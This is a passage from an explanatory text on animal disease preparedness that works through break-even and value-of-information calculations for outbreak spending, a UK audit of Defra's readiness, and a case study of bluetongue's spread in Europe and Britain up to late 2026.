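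The test is most useful when people disagree about the probability of an outbreak but agree on whether it is above or below the break-even figure, because a better estimate would not then change the decision. The German record was compatible with an outbreak rate of anywhere from about 0.07% to 15% a year. If every outbreak were a major one, then at any rate in that range a precaution that cut the damage by a quarter would justify spending £50,000 a year even if outbreaks cost only £0.5 billion each, but not £250 million a year even if they cost £6 billion each.

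The planner also has to test each increase in spending separately. In the earlier vaccine bank example, the large bank cost £5 million and avoided £90 million of damage, so it was better than doing nothing at any probability above 5.6%. But it cost £3 million more than the small bank and avoided only £40 million more damage, so it was better than the small bank only above 7.5%. At a probability of 6%, a ministry that compared the large bank only with doing nothing would buy it, even though the small bank had a lower expected loss.

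### When the saving is unknown too

The loss avoided may be almost as hard to estimate as the probability. In the example, the cost of an outbreak varies twelvefold, so the break-even probability does too. The assumption that extra staff would cut the damage by a quarter is also a guess. If the reduction could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the break-even probability would range from 0.3% to 40%, a factor of 120. The German outbreak rate was uncertain by a factor of 220, so the break-even test removes little of the planner's uncertainty.

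A planner who is willing to weight different outbreak sizes should average the losses, not the break-even probabilities. If outbreaks of £0.5 billion and £6 billion are equally likely, the extra staff would avoid an average of £812 million per outbreak and break even at an annual outbreak probability of 1.2%. Averaging the break-even probabilities for the two sizes, 8% and 0.7%, would give 4.3%, and a ministry that used this figure might wrongly refuse to fund the staff. But weighting outbreak sizes means assigning probabilities again, from even fewer cases.

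The planner can also assume a probability and work out how much damage the spending must avoid. If the annual probability is 1%, spending £10 million a year has to avoid £1 billion of damage per outbreak to break even. That is a sixth of the damage from a £6 billion outbreak, which a better-staffed service might manage, but twice the total cost of a £0.5 billion one. Vets who have worked in outbreaks are probably better at judging what extra staff would achieve than at judging an annual probability.

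### Veterinary services in 18 countries

*A Cost–Benefit Analysis of Preparing National Veterinary Services for Transboundary Animal Disease* (Gilbert, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) treats both the outbreak probability and the effect of preparation as unknown. It covers 18 countries in East Africa, West Africa and South East Asia, using budget plans from a World Organisation for Animal Health programme that assesses veterinary services. For each country, it compares current spending with a plan to improve the whole service and with a cheaper plan limited to the skills needed in emergencies.

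Several of the same researchers had explained the method in *Preparing for animal health emergencies* (Adamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020). In state-contingent analysis, the analyst replaces a continuous range of outcomes with a few distinct states and describes the damage and the response in each. Gilbert and colleagues used three states: no outbreak, a limited outbreak and a major one. They set the limited outbreak at the median size of outbreaks reported worldwide between 2015 and 2019, and the major one at the 99th percentile.

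| Disease | Share of national population at risk, limited | Share at risk, major | Output lost that year, limited | Output lost, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth disease (cattle) | 0.045% | 13.1% | 0.002% | 6.8% |
| African swine fever (pigs) | 0.004% | 9.4% | 0.011% | 24.7% |
| Avian influenza (chickens) | 0.017% | 6.6% | 0.008% | 9.4% |

Limited outbreaks cost almost nothing in comparison, so nearly all the benefit of preparation comes from stopping them from becoming major. Gilbert and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with varying prices and losses, added up costs and benefits over ten years, and discounted future amounts by 5% a year. They then looked for the combinations of probabilities at which the investment broke even. These follow a simple rule:

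P(major outbreak in a year) × P(service averts it) = K

K is the extra spending divided by what the country would save if a major outbreak threatened every year and the service averted every one. If K were 2%, for example, the investment would break even with a 20% chance of an outbreak and a 10% chance of averting it, or with 4% and 50%. If the chance of an outbreak were below 2%, even a perfect service would cost more than it saved.

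The cheaper plan generally did better than the full one. In two countries, averting emergencies would by itself cover the full plan's cost only if major outbreaks were very likely and the service was very good at averting them. The prospects were best in South East Asia and worst in East Africa. Countries gained most if they had many livestock, increasingly intensive farms, a trade surplus in livestock products and low existing spending on vets.

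These results show what an official must believe for the investment to pay, but not whether those beliefs are true. Gilbert and colleagues did not measure how far extra spending improves the chance of averting a major outbreak, which they consider critical to interpreting the results. That chance also depends on the police, other agencies and legal powers. They left out human illness, export losses and the everyday benefits of a better service, all of which would make investment more attractive. On the other hand, if countries fail to report many small outbreaks, major ones make up a smaller share of the total than the data suggest.

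Adamson and colleagues overstate their case when they write that defining the states removes ambiguity, although they accept that unpredicted events can still occur. The probabilities of the states are still unknown, and there is no separate state for an outbreak worse than the 99th percentile. Adamson and colleagues also argue for a discount rate close to zero when preparing for catastrophes, while the later study used 5%. At 5%, £1 a year for ten years is worth £7.72 today, so a large initial outlay needs about 30% more in yearly benefits to break even than it would with no discounting.

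### Capacity that serves many diseases

A precaution that works against several diseases can break even when each disease is less likely, because their probabilities add up. Suppose the extra staff cost £10 million a year and would save £500 million in a major outbreak of any of four diseases. They would break even if each disease had an annual probability of 0.5%. A vaccine bank with the same cost and savings that covered only one disease would break even if that disease had an annual probability of 2%. The risk register's upper limits for its four diseases are about 1% a year each, so the staff might be worthwhile even if no single disease would justify them.

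Shared capacity can also help against a disease nobody has thought of. Adamson and colleagues found 83 agents on American, Chinese and international lists of organisms and toxins that could be used as weapons, 40 of which directly affect livestock or horses. A government could not prepare separately for each, let alone for new ones. The researchers recommend combining plans for specific diseases with general capacity, such as diagnostic laboratories and routine surveillance, but warn that each extra pound will reduce the risk by less than the last.

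But staff who could respond to any of four diseases cannot respond fully to two at once. In 2023, England's Animal and Plant Health Agency modelled a year with continuing avian influenza and a small outbreak of African swine fever. According to the National Audit Office, the agency had 2,930 staff but would have needed 3,660 to 4,100, depending on the time of year, to respond to both diseases and keep up its normal work. If outbreaks tend to coincide, adding up the savings from separate outbreaks overstates the value of a shared reserve.

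A failure at a shared laboratory can also disrupt work on every disease it handles at once. The agency has 98% of its high-containment laboratories at its Weybridge site, and Defra scores the risk of the site failing at 25 out of 25, the maximum. The main new laboratories there will not be ready until about 2035. Because construction takes so long, a ministry cannot wait for an outbreak before deciding to build a laboratory, although it can hire vets in stages.

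### What information is worth

If a precaution falls close to its break-even point, it may be worth finding out more before deciding. The value of information is how much the expected loss would fall if the planner could resolve an uncertainty before choosing. For perfect information, the formula is:

EVPI = [min over actions i of Σ pₖCᵢₖ] − Σ pₖ[min over actions i of Cᵢₖ]

Here Cᵢₖ is the cost of action i if model k is true, and pₖ is the probability of model k. The first term is the expected cost of the best single action. The second is the expected cost if the planner could choose the best action after learning which model was true. If the same action were best under every model, the two terms would be equal and the information would have no value.

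Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, applied this to a foot-and-mouth outbreak in the UK. They simulated its spread among 188,496 farms under four culling policies. The main uncertainty was how far the virus would travel between farms, so they compared the pattern seen in 2001 with shorter-range and longer-range patterns. All the policies involved culling on infected farms, and the stricter ones also covered "dangerous contacts", which are farms that might have been exposed. The table shows the value of the cattle and sheep lost, in millions of pounds.

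| Pattern of spread | Infected farms only | Plus dangerous contacts | Plus contacts and neighbouring farms | Plus contacts and all farms within 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | 85 | 55 | 82 | 260 |
| As in 2001 | 5,129 | 1,901 | 1,162 | 2,538 |
| Long range | 284 | 221 | 378 | 382 |
| Average, with half the weight on 2001 | 2,657 | 1,020 | 696 | 1,429 |
| Average, with equal weights | 1,833 | 726 | 541 | 1,060 |

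The published table gives 221 instead of 378 for culling on neighbouring farms under the long-range pattern. This is probably a copying error, because the published averages are correct only if the figure is about 378.

With half the weight on the 2001 pattern, the best single policy is to cull on neighbouring farms as well as dangerous contacts, at an expected cost of £696 million. A planner who knew the pattern in advance would spare the neighbouring farms under the other two patterns, reducing the expected cost to £650 million. Knowing the pattern is therefore worth £45.9 million, or 6.6% of the cost. With equal weights on the three patterns, it is worth £61.2 million, or 11.3%. Choosing a sensible policy matters much more than knowing the pattern. With half the weight on the 2001 pattern, culling only on infected farms would cost about £2 billion more than the best policy.

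Some information is also much easier to get before an outbreak than during one. Bradbury, Probert and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns*, used a related model, starting from the state of the 2001 epidemic when the government banned animal movements. They considered vaccinating cattle within 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 km of each infected farm. They did not know whether the vaccine would protect 50%, 70% or 90% of animals, whether it would take two, four or six days to work, or whether teams could give 20,000, 35,000 or 50,000 doses a day. They weighted the 27 possible combinations equally and simulated each one 2,000 times for every policy.

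Vaccinating within 7 km was the cheapest policy on average, at £891 million. Knowing beforehand the daily vaccination capacity, how well the vaccine worked and how quickly it took effect would save another £55 million, 221,900 animals and 4.3 days. Knowing the capacity alone would provide 96.6% of the financial saving. With few doses a day, teams should concentrate on a small area, because in a large one the virus could escape before they finished. Knowing how well the vaccine worked would help only a little, and knowing how quickly it took effect would not improve the choice at all.

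A ministry can investigate its vaccination capacity without waiting for an outbreak, and can increase it by signing contracts and training teams. Knowing the capacity would save about £53 million in an outbreak like the one simulated. If an exercise to measure it cost £1 million and the result remained valid for five years, the exercise would cost £200,000 a year and break even at an annual outbreak probability of about 0.4%. The result would still be imperfect, since teams might vaccinate fewer animals if infected farms were far apart.

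Both studies count a narrow range of costs. Bradbury and colleagues counted £1,000 for each culled cow or bull, £100 for each culled sheep and £20 for each vaccination. They left out tourism and exports, although vaccinating can lengthen export bans. In their model, culling only on infected farms and dangerous contacts cost £2.01 billion, and every vaccination policy cost less. That result might not hold if trade losses were included.

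### Learning during an outbreak

Because officials cannot resolve every uncertainty in advance, they can use adaptive management, which means planning to learn while acting. They first agree on an objective, list the possible actions, build competing models and decide what to monitor. During the outbreak, they compare events with each model's predictions, give more weight to the models that did well, and switch to another action if it now looks better. In 2001, British officials moved from culling on farms classed as dangerous contacts to culling on neighbouring farms within about a month, but they had no prior plan for using what they learned. Such a plan can change the first action as well as the later ones.

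Shea and colleagues tested a plan that allowed one policy change, a month into the outbreak. They assumed that officials would know the true pattern of spread by then and could switch at no cost. With half the weight on the 2001 pattern, the best plan still began with culling on neighbouring farms, and the chance to change saved only £0.78 million, or 1.7% of the value of perfect information. With equal weights, the best plan began with the milder policy of culling only infected farms and dangerous contacts, and the chance to change saved £20.1 million, or about 33% of the value of perfect information.

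Learning a month into a fast outbreak therefore gives only part of the benefit of knowing at the start, and sometimes almost none. If officials thought the 2001 pattern likely, they had to act harshly at once. If they later learned that this was unnecessary, they could not bring back the culled animals. In the researchers' other example, a measles vaccination campaign, learning within 15 to 60 days captured 90% to 100% of the value, because health workers could start with young children and extend the campaign to older ones later.

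Officials also cannot start learning until someone reports the disease. In *Modelling the Impact of Reporting Rates on Outbreak Detection*, Abell, Le and colleagues (2026) simulated foot-and-mouth disease on 40 Australian dairy farms with 350 cattle each. Once more than 5% of a herd was visibly ill, the farmer's daily chance of reporting was the reporting rate multiplied by the share of the herd infected. The researchers varied the rate from 0.1 to 1 and ran 1,000 simulations at each value.

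Higher reporting rates led to earlier detection and smaller outbreaks, but with diminishing returns. If a whole herd stayed infected, its owner would take an average of ten days to report at a rate of 0.1, two days at 0.5 and one day at 1. Persuading the most reluctant farmers therefore gains the most time. In one simulated outbreak, the first report came on day 16, by which time animal movements had already started a second cluster of infected farms.

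The reporting rate had little effect on which control policy was best. Whatever the rate, vaccinating around infected farms with a perfect vaccine led to the fewest farms losing their herds in 30% to 35% of simulations, while culling around infected farms gave the best result in only 11% to 16%. Knowing the reporting rate would therefore help little in choosing a policy, although raising it would be valuable. Abell and colleagues conclude that in a situation like the one they modelled, money would be better spent on improving surveillance than on studying farmers' behaviour to choose a policy.

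In the model, farmers report at the same rate under every policy. Real farmers might be slower to report if they expected officials to cull their neighbours' herds, which would make culling less effective than it appears in the model. The figures for animal movements are also arbitrary, because Australian movement data are not public, so the timing of detection in the model is only illustrative.

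### The audit of UK preparedness

Defra's planning shows how hard these methods are to apply. In December 2022, after worsening outbreaks of avian influenza, the department added the risk of an outbreak it could not handle to its principal risk register. It scored the risk at 20 out of 25, and the score had not changed when the National Audit Office reported in June 2025. In 2024, Defra had raised the highest score it considered tolerable from 12 to 16.

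Raising the limit cut the gap between the actual and tolerable scores from eight points to four without reducing the risk. Government guidance allows this because it defines the tolerable level as what an organisation will accept given its current constraints, including funding. Under the guidance, organisations are also meant to set an optimal level based on their objectives, but Defra had not done so. An info-gap planner who raised the critical cost whenever money was short would have the same problem.

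A score out of 25 also cannot replace the numbers in the break-even formula. Defra did not fully know what it spent on animal health or how much routine work it gave up during outbreaks. It had also struggled to value the benefits of its investments, including a programme to trace livestock movements on which it had spent £181 million by March 2025, with an estimated lifetime cost of £563 million. In *PAC inquiry on animal disease resilience* (2025), the National Farmers' Union asked Defra for a comprehensive assessment of the economic impact of potential outbreaks, which would at least be a starting point for estimating the loss avoided.

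Defra commits resources in stages. Its interim permanent secretary, David Hill, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that "we do not resource at a level to have a standing capability" for some worst cases. Instead, it would move its own staff from routine work and call on other countries and, if necessary, the armed forces. This avoids paying for idle vets, and it could be the right choice if the worst outbreaks are rare enough. But Defra had no break-even calculation to show that they were, and most of the 18 agency teams surveyed in June 2024 were not confident that they could respond to the two most severe categories of outbreak.

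The approach also assumes quiet years in which staff can do their normal work and prepare for the next emergency. Hill said the department had been in "semi-permanent response mode" for a few years. The agency met 54% of its performance targets in 2022–23, down from 74% in 2019–20. Outbreaks increasingly caused it to miss targets by taking staff away from other work. The committee's MPs concluded in November 2025 that responding to medium-sized outbreaks had diverted resources from preparing for future ones, as The Grocer reported.

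Learning from outbreaks requires good records and agreed points at which to change course, and the auditors found weaknesses in both. Field teams filled in paper forms that other staff typed into a database. The agency tracked some measures during outbreaks, but had no comprehensive set of thresholds to show how close it was to being overwhelmed. It reviewed its response to the 2023 bluetongue outbreak and found that response unfit for purpose, but had not finished making the recommended changes when the next outbreak began in 2024. Defra had not updated its strategy for foot-and-mouth disease since 2011.

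The government has since accepted several of the MPs' recommendations. In autumn 2025, more than 500 people took part in Exercise Aspen, a real-time simulation of a national foot-and-mouth outbreak, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. The government has promised to review all the agency's surveillance by February 2027 and to update its strategies for foot-and-mouth disease and three other high-risk diseases by March 2027.

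## Whether past outbreak rates still apply, on the evidence of bluetongue

A break-even test requires a planner to judge whether the true outbreak rate is above or below a threshold. The main evidence is past outbreaks, which are a good guide only if the rate stays roughly the same. Bluetongue, a midge-borne livestock disease, is a useful test of that assumption. Northern Europe had no recorded outbreaks before 2006 and has since had two large epidemics, 17 years apart.

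### How midges carry the virus

Bluetongue spreads mainly through biting midges of the genus *Culicoides*, and rarely by contact between animals. A midge picks up the virus when it feeds on an infected animal's blood. The virus multiplies inside the midge, and once it reaches the salivary glands, the midge can infect the next animal it bites. Whether the midge lives long enough for this depends on the temperature.

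Bibard, Martinetti and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative risk assessment for the introduction of bluetongue virus into mainland Europe*, give formulas for the main northern midges. At a temperature of T °C, the daily rates are:

Virus development: v = 0.0003 × T × (T − 10.4), or zero below 10.4 °C

Midge death: μ = 0.015 × e^(0.063T)

If a midge bites a times a day, the average number of bites it gives after becoming infectious is:

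[v / (v + μ)] × (a / μ)

The first part is the chance that the virus finishes developing before the midge dies, and the second is the number of times the midge bites in the rest of its life. Bibard and colleagues also provide a formula for a, which rises with temperature. Together, the formulas give the following results.

| Temperature | Days for the virus to develop | Average life of a midge, in days | Days between bites | Infectious bites per infected midge |
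|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 174 | 31 | 17 | 0.3 |
| 15 °C | 48 | 26 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 °C | 17 | 19 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 25 °C | 9 | 14 | 4 | 2.1 |

Midges die sooner in warm weather, but the virus develops so much faster that the number of infectious bites nearly doubles between 15 °C and 20 °C. These figures are rough, partly because nobody has managed to breed the northern midge species in a laboratory (England, Balenghien and colleagues, 2026, *The changing landscape of bluetongue in northern Europe*). They still help explain why most cases occur in late summer and autumn.

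Bluetongue virus has more than 30 serotypes, determined mainly by one protein, VP2. Countries must report 24 of them to the World Organisation for Animal Health. As with foot-and-mouth disease, a vaccine for one serotype may give little protection against the others. When serotype 3 reached the Netherlands in 2023, some farmers were still vaccinating against serotype 8. An experimental vaccine could combine several serotypes in one dose, but the European Union (EU) allows only inactivated vaccines, which generally protect against the serotypes they contain.

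### Two epidemics in the Netherlands

Five bluetongue serotypes reached Mediterranean Europe between 1998 and 2006. North-west Europe had no recorded cases until August 2006, when serotype 8 appeared in the south-east of the Netherlands. The usual southern carrier, *Culicoides imicola*, doesn't live there, but local midges could spread the virus, which also survived the winter. A planner who had relied on the absence of *C. imicola* would have misjudged how the virus could spread as well as the rate of outbreaks.

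| Year | Dutch holdings affected | Serotype |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 185 | 8 |
| 2007 | 6,442 | 8 |
| 2008 | 60 | 8 |
| 2009–2022 | no clinical cases | – |
| 2023 | about 6,000 | 3 |
| 2024 | over 8,000 | 3 |
| 2025 | none detected | – |

The first epidemic grew similarly elsewhere. Between 2006 and 2007, the number of affected holdings rose from 695 to 6,870 in Belgium and from seven to 15,253 in France, where it reached 23,959 in 2008. Vaccines against serotype 8 became available in 2008. Holwerda, Santman-Berends and colleagues (2024) report in *Emergence of Bluetongue Virus Serotype 3, the Netherlands, September 2023* that by the end of 2008, over 80% of the Dutch animals tested had antibodies from infection or vaccination. The Netherlands became officially free of bluetongue in February 2012, and annual surveys confirmed this through 2022.

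On 3 September 2023, two veterinary practices in the middle of the Netherlands reported sick sheep, and sequencing identified bluetongue serotype 3. That serotype had been in Sicily since 2017 and Sardinia since 2018, but the first vaccines against it did not reach Dutch farms until spring 2024. More holdings had cases in 2024 than in 2023, despite widespread vaccination. England and colleagues think there were no cases in 2025 probably because of immunity from two years of infections and vaccination.

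Serotype 12 was first found in Europe in 2024, in the Netherlands, where it infected between 0.3% and 9.3% of the animals on each of 12 farms. Surveillance found no more Dutch cases in 2025. Britain had a single case, on a Kent cattle farm in February 2025. It is unclear why serotype 12 disappeared while serotype 3 spread across the continent.

### The spread up to late 2026

Serotype 3 kept spreading elsewhere in Europe during the Dutch lull in 2025. In France, 6,709 more holdings reported it between June 2025 and January 2026. It also reached new countries. According to two UK import notices, *Outbreak of bluetongue virus in Lithuania* (2025) and *Outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* (2026), Lithuania confirmed an outbreak and lost its disease-free status on 10 October 2025, and the Republic of Ireland did so on 23 January 2026.

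Britain had its worst bluetongue season in 2026. The table uses figures from the government page *Bluetongue latest situation* (2026), whose seasons run from July to June.

| Season | Cases in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 73 premises (126 animals) |
| 2024–25 | 163 |
| 2025–26 | 348 |
| 2026–27, up to 27 November | 3,598 |

Counting methods alone can't explain the tenfold rise in 2026, but they make the smaller changes harder to interpret. The government first counted infected animals and now counts premises, including some where vets diagnosed the disease from symptoms without a test. For the 2024 season, England et al. report 265 affected holdings, while the government reports 163 cases.

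A newer strain of serotype 8 is also spreading. An older strain, which usually causes few symptoms, had been circulating in France since 2015. The new one appeared there in 2023, and animals on 17,038 French holdings showed symptoms of it between August 2024 and June 2025. It has since spread through Switzerland, Italy and Austria into southern Germany, according to *Bluetongue Disease (BT)*, a page from the Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut. The institute said it could not predict how far or how fast the strain would spread in 2026. Britain found serotype 8 on 12 premises in 2025–26 but had found none in the new season by late November.

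A planner counting serotypes would not record the new strain as an arrival. That is reasonable for choosing vaccines, since the existing serotype 8 vaccines work against both strains, but less so for estimating damage, because the new strain causes more severe disease.

### How the estimate depends on what is counted

Bluetongue first reached mainland Europe in 1956, when serotype 10 appeared in Spain and Portugal. At the end of 2005, a Dutch planner could have counted 50 years without an outbreak. From that record, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the annual probability of an outbreak, or about one outbreak every 17 years. The second Dutch epidemic began 17 years after the first. The record was therefore compatible with what followed, but it did not prove that bluetongue would stay away.

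The opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, came soon afterwards. In 2011, Troffaes and Gosling used bluetongue as an example of how quickly the odds can change. They noted that some European countries had considered it extremely unlikely until a few years before, but that outbreaks were now "expected every couple of years". If outbreaks occurred at a constant rate of one every two years, the chance of 11 calendar years without one would be 0.4%, yet the Netherlands had none from 2012 to 2022. The forecast was much better for France, where serotype 1 appeared in Corsica in 2013, serotype 8 returned to the mainland in 2015 and serotype 4 arrived there in 2017.

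In 2008, Dutch authorities detected two serotypes besides 8, 3 and 12: serotype 6 (a strain from a live vaccine) and serotype 1 (in cattle imported from Spain). The next table shows the annual rates that different counts would give at the end of 2025.

| What the planner counts | Number | Rate since 1956 | Rate since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large epidemics | 2 | 1 in 35 years | 1 in 10 years |
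| Arrivals of a new serotype | 5 | 1 in 14 years | 1 in 4 years |
| Arrivals per serotype, averaged over the 24 notifiable ones | 0.21 | 1 in 336 years | 1 in 96 years |

The estimates differ by a factor of 84, and as with foot-and-mouth disease, the right one depends on the decision. The last row applies to stockpiling vaccine for a single serotype, although it is an average and serotypes differ greatly. Adding other midge-borne viruses, such as Schmallenberg, would raise the count again. In September 2026, vets found the Shamonda-like virus in a newborn Dutch calf for the first time, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Eerste vondst shamonda-like-virus bij pasgeboren kalf* (2026).

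The starting date matters almost as much. Counting from 2006 overstates the rate because the period starts with an epidemic, while counting from 2007 includes only one large epidemic in 19 years. But counting from 1956 assumes that the 1960s are still a fair guide to the 2020s.

### Constant and switching rates

As a rough test of that assumption, suppose the rate was constant from 1956 to 2025. Each arrival would then have been equally likely to fall in any year, so the chance that all k arrivals fell in the last 20 years would be (20/70)^k. This is 8% for the two large epidemics, which is weak evidence of a change, and 0.2% for the five serotypes, which is much stronger evidence. Some of that difference probably comes from better detection, since genetic testing of imported cattle was not possible in 1970.

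Even since 2006, cases have come in runs. Dutch holdings had clinical cases in five of the 20 years from 2006 to 2025, so a planner who assumed a constant chance would put it at 25% a year. The planner could instead let the chance depend on whether the previous year had cases. Three of the five years with cases were followed by another year with cases, compared with only one of the 14 clear years from 2009 to 2022.

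| Model | Chance of cases after a clear year | Chance of cases after a year with cases |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25% | 25% |
| Switching | 7% | 60% |

Given the outcome in 2006, the sequence of the next 19 years is about 17 times as likely under the best-fitting switching model as under the best-fitting constant model. The switching model needs one extra parameter, but that is a large improvement for so few data. The two models also lead to different plans, because after a clear year, the chance of at least one year with cases in the next five is 76% under the constant model and 31% under the switching model.

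The switching model is still crude. The 7% comes from a single change, in 2023, and its 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 34%. The model also treats all clear years alike. In 2012 France had just regained its disease-free status and Belgium had no known cases, but in 2025 both had the virus. Immunity also differed between clear years. If farmers had stopped vaccinating after 2008 and replaced a quarter of their animals each year, the immune share of the Dutch herd would have fallen from 80% to 25% in four years and below 5% in ten, leaving the herd more vulnerable the longer it went without an outbreak.

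A planner also can't directly observe whether conditions have changed. Suppose bluetongue arrives once every 50 years under quiet conditions and once every five years under active ones, and the planner at first thinks the two equally likely. If conditions never changed, 50 years without an arrival would leave almost no doubt that they were quiet, and the estimated rate would fall to 2% a year. If conditions had a 5% chance of switching each year, the probability that they were active would never fall below about 23%, because they could have become active recently. The estimated rate would level off at about 6% a year, or one arrival every 16 years, however many years passed without an arrival.

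These rates are invented, but the limit on reassurance applies to any model in which conditions can change unnoticed. A planner who thinks conditions can change should give less weight to old years, which leaves less data for estimating the current rate. Conditions might also become unlike any in the record, and then neither model would help much.

### Climate, trade and wind

If planners knew what had changed, they could estimate the rate from its causes instead of waiting for more epidemics. The rate of epidemics is the product of two quantities:

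Epidemic rate = arrival rate × chance that an arrival spreads widely

In the Netherlands, two of the five bluetongue serotypes that arrived caused large epidemics, so the estimated chance that an arriving serotype causes one is 40%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 85%. Trade and wind mainly affect how often serotypes arrive, and climate mainly affects the chance that they spread.

The evidence for climate as a cause is partly circumstantial. Temperatures rose in the outbreak areas as the disease emerged, several strains spread from different sources at about the same time, and farming and land use changed little. Several modelling studies found that the potential for transmission had increased substantially since 1990. In northern Europe, they attributed the increase mainly to the virus developing faster inside midges, which fits the temperature table above.

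Other evidence is less clear. A genetic analysis of 113 outbreaks between 1998 and 2012 found no significant effect of temperature on bluetongue's spread, though it used monthly averages and assumed a straight-line response, which could have hidden a temperature threshold. The northern limit of the midge *C. imicola* in mainland France barely moved between 2003 and 2021. Over 40 years of trapping at two sites in England, midges became more numerous and were active for longer at one site but not at the other.

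Warming can explain why bluetongue now spreads more easily once it reaches the north, but not why the Netherlands was free of it for 14 years and then had thousands of cases. Temperatures did not fall back between the epidemics. Something else must have determined when the virus arrived, and perhaps immunity determined how long it stayed.

Trade in live animals is a proven route for bluetongue, and several countries have found infected cattle in imported consignments. Pregnant heifers that had tested negative for the virus travelled from the Netherlands to Northern Ireland in January 2008 and gave birth to infected calves. The return of serotype 8 to France in 2015 may have come from frozen bull semen collected during the earlier epidemic. If so, the virus could remain infectious in frozen semen for years, and years without an outbreak would be little guide to the risk. International trade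 in live animals has grown considerably over the past 20 years. But the infected imports that Britain and Northern Ireland found after 2008 did not start outbreaks, because of the time of year and quick action by the authorities.

There is much less evidence that goods carry infected midges. One study followed cut flowers from East Africa through the production chain and found no midges at the last stage, which includes cold storage. Few researchers have checked aircraft or livestock lorries, which partly explains why there is so little evidence.

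Wind can carry midges up to 700 km over water. Infected midges from the continent very probably caused the two separate bluetongue incursions into Britain in 2023 and another in 2024. There is no evidence that the virus survived the British winter between those years, so the apparently continuous outbreak was at least three separate arrivals.

Bibard and colleagues modelled whether wind could have carried serotype 3 from Sardinia to other parts of Europe. They simulated air currents from 290 starting points, nine times a day, over 36 weeks of each year from 2020 to 2022. If midges could fly for at most 24 hours, the risk stayed within the Mediterranean basin. With longer flights, it extended to northern Italy and mainland France and Spain. The model depends on guesses, such as that a quarter of midges get swept up by the wind, but it gives little support to a direct flight from Sardinia to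 the Netherlands. Wind better explains spread from an infected neighbour than a jump across the continent.

Nobody knows how the virus entered in either 2006 or 2023. After the second arrival, Holwerda and colleagues looked for earlier infections in milk that dairy farms had submitted in August 2023. Of 991 samples, 36 tested positive or possibly positive for antibodies, and 24 of those came from farms with a record of vaccination. The other 12 farms were scattered. Seven of them were near the Belgian or German border, where farmers might have vaccinated without leaving a record. The researchers found no antibodies in the region of the first cases.

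This makes widespread earlier infection unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small undetected outbreak. The team tested about 50 herds in each of 20 areas, and by the rule of three, up to 6% of the herds in an area could be infected even if none of the 50 tested positive. The survey also tested only cows' milk, so it could not detect infection in sheep, where the first cases were reported. Without knowing how the virus arrived, a planner can't say whether stricter import tests would have prevented either epidemic.

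### How control policy followed

Britain began by trying to contain the virus. In November 2023, officials set up a zone around the first infected farm in Kent and tested all the cattle, sheep and other ruminants in it. During the 2024 season, they repeatedly extended a larger zone in the east of England westwards. On 1 July 2025, they extended it to the whole of England, so farmers could move animals within the country without a bluetongue licence or test. Wales followed on 10 November 2025.

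Scotland waited longer to introduce a control zone. It was not yet introducing one when it confirmed its second affected farm in August 2026, according to FarmingUK's *Bluetongue spreads north as Scotland confirms second affected farm* (2026). It later restricted movements in the south-west, then extended the zone to the whole country on 3 October. The Scottish Government's *Bluetongue* states that animals can now move between the Scottish, English and Welsh zones without vaccination or a test.

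The UK government dropped controls within England and Wales on the grounds that they were "no longer considered effective" (*Livestock keepers urged to be on high alert and consider vaccination*). That is plausible for a virus that midges carry across the sea. Still, controls at the borders may have delayed its spread. England had 324 cases in 2025–26, Wales had 24 and Scotland had none. Distance from the continent and cooler weather could also explain these differences, and there was no comparable region without controls to check against.

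The surge in 2026 also does not prove that lifting the controls was a mistake. England had already lifted its internal restrictions before the much quieter 2025–26 season. The Welsh Government's *Restrictions on animal movements related to bluetongue* (2025), a page it has since updated, attributes favourable conditions for the virus in 2026 to hot summer weather. Immunity was probably also low, since only 6% to 10% of the UK's breeding stock had been vaccinated by January 2026.

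Officials still try to contain some serotypes. In Wales, they no longer restrict farms where they find serotype 3, but they do restrict farms with serotype 8 and may cull infected animals there. Switzerland made a similar distinction in 2025. It restricts only sick animals for serotypes 3 and 8, which it considers endemic, but would try to contain a new serotype. These policies allow for a change in the outbreak rate without treating all future arrivals as inevitable. Containment may be worthwhile because some arrivals die out, as serotype 12 did, although nobody knows whether control measures made any difference in that case.

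In a broader change, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/169* (2026) moved bluetongue from EU disease category C to categories D and E. Category C allows countries to run optional eradication programmes and requires measures to protect disease-free areas, while D covers movements between countries and E covers surveillance. The Commission's reasons were that midges had become more abundant and persistent, more serotypes were widespread, and control was less feasible. The change was due to take effect on 15 July 2026, but *Corrección de errores del Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/169 de la Comisión* (2026), published two days earlier, postponed it to 1 November.

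Ireland had already decided against eradication or culling. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Bluetongue virus policy update for June 2026* (2026) reports the official view that more than three years of experience in other European countries had shown eradication to be impossible. That may be true of serotype 3 under present conditions, but it is not true of bluetongue in general, because the Netherlands eliminated serotype 8 after 2008 through a large voluntary vaccination campaign.

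Defra raised its rating of the risk of bluetongue entering Great Britain only after the virus had become established. In December 2024, after cases in two successive seasons, it rated the risk as low, meaning that incursions are rare. It raised the rating to medium, meaning that they occur regularly, in August 2025, according to its *Updated Outbreak Assessment #13 Bluetongue Virus in Europe* (2025). Part of the increase was seasonal, because midges are less active in December than in August.

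### Data that would settle the rate

Waiting for more arrivals would take too long. A planner needs roughly eight arrivals to estimate a constant rate to within about a factor of two. At the recent Dutch rate of one new serotype every four years, that would take 32 years, and conditions could change again in that time.

Better records of arrivals that failed to spread widely would be more useful. Most incursions of serotypes other than 3 and 8 have been small, and they are the best evidence of how often the virus arrives and how often it spreads. Countries can find them only if they keep testing for every serotype, even after an epidemic starts. Germany stopped routine serotyping to save money and laboratory capacity while serotype 3 was the only one it had found. Belgium stopped confirming suspected cases in September 2024, after 2,903 holdings had tested positive, so its true total was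 probably much higher.

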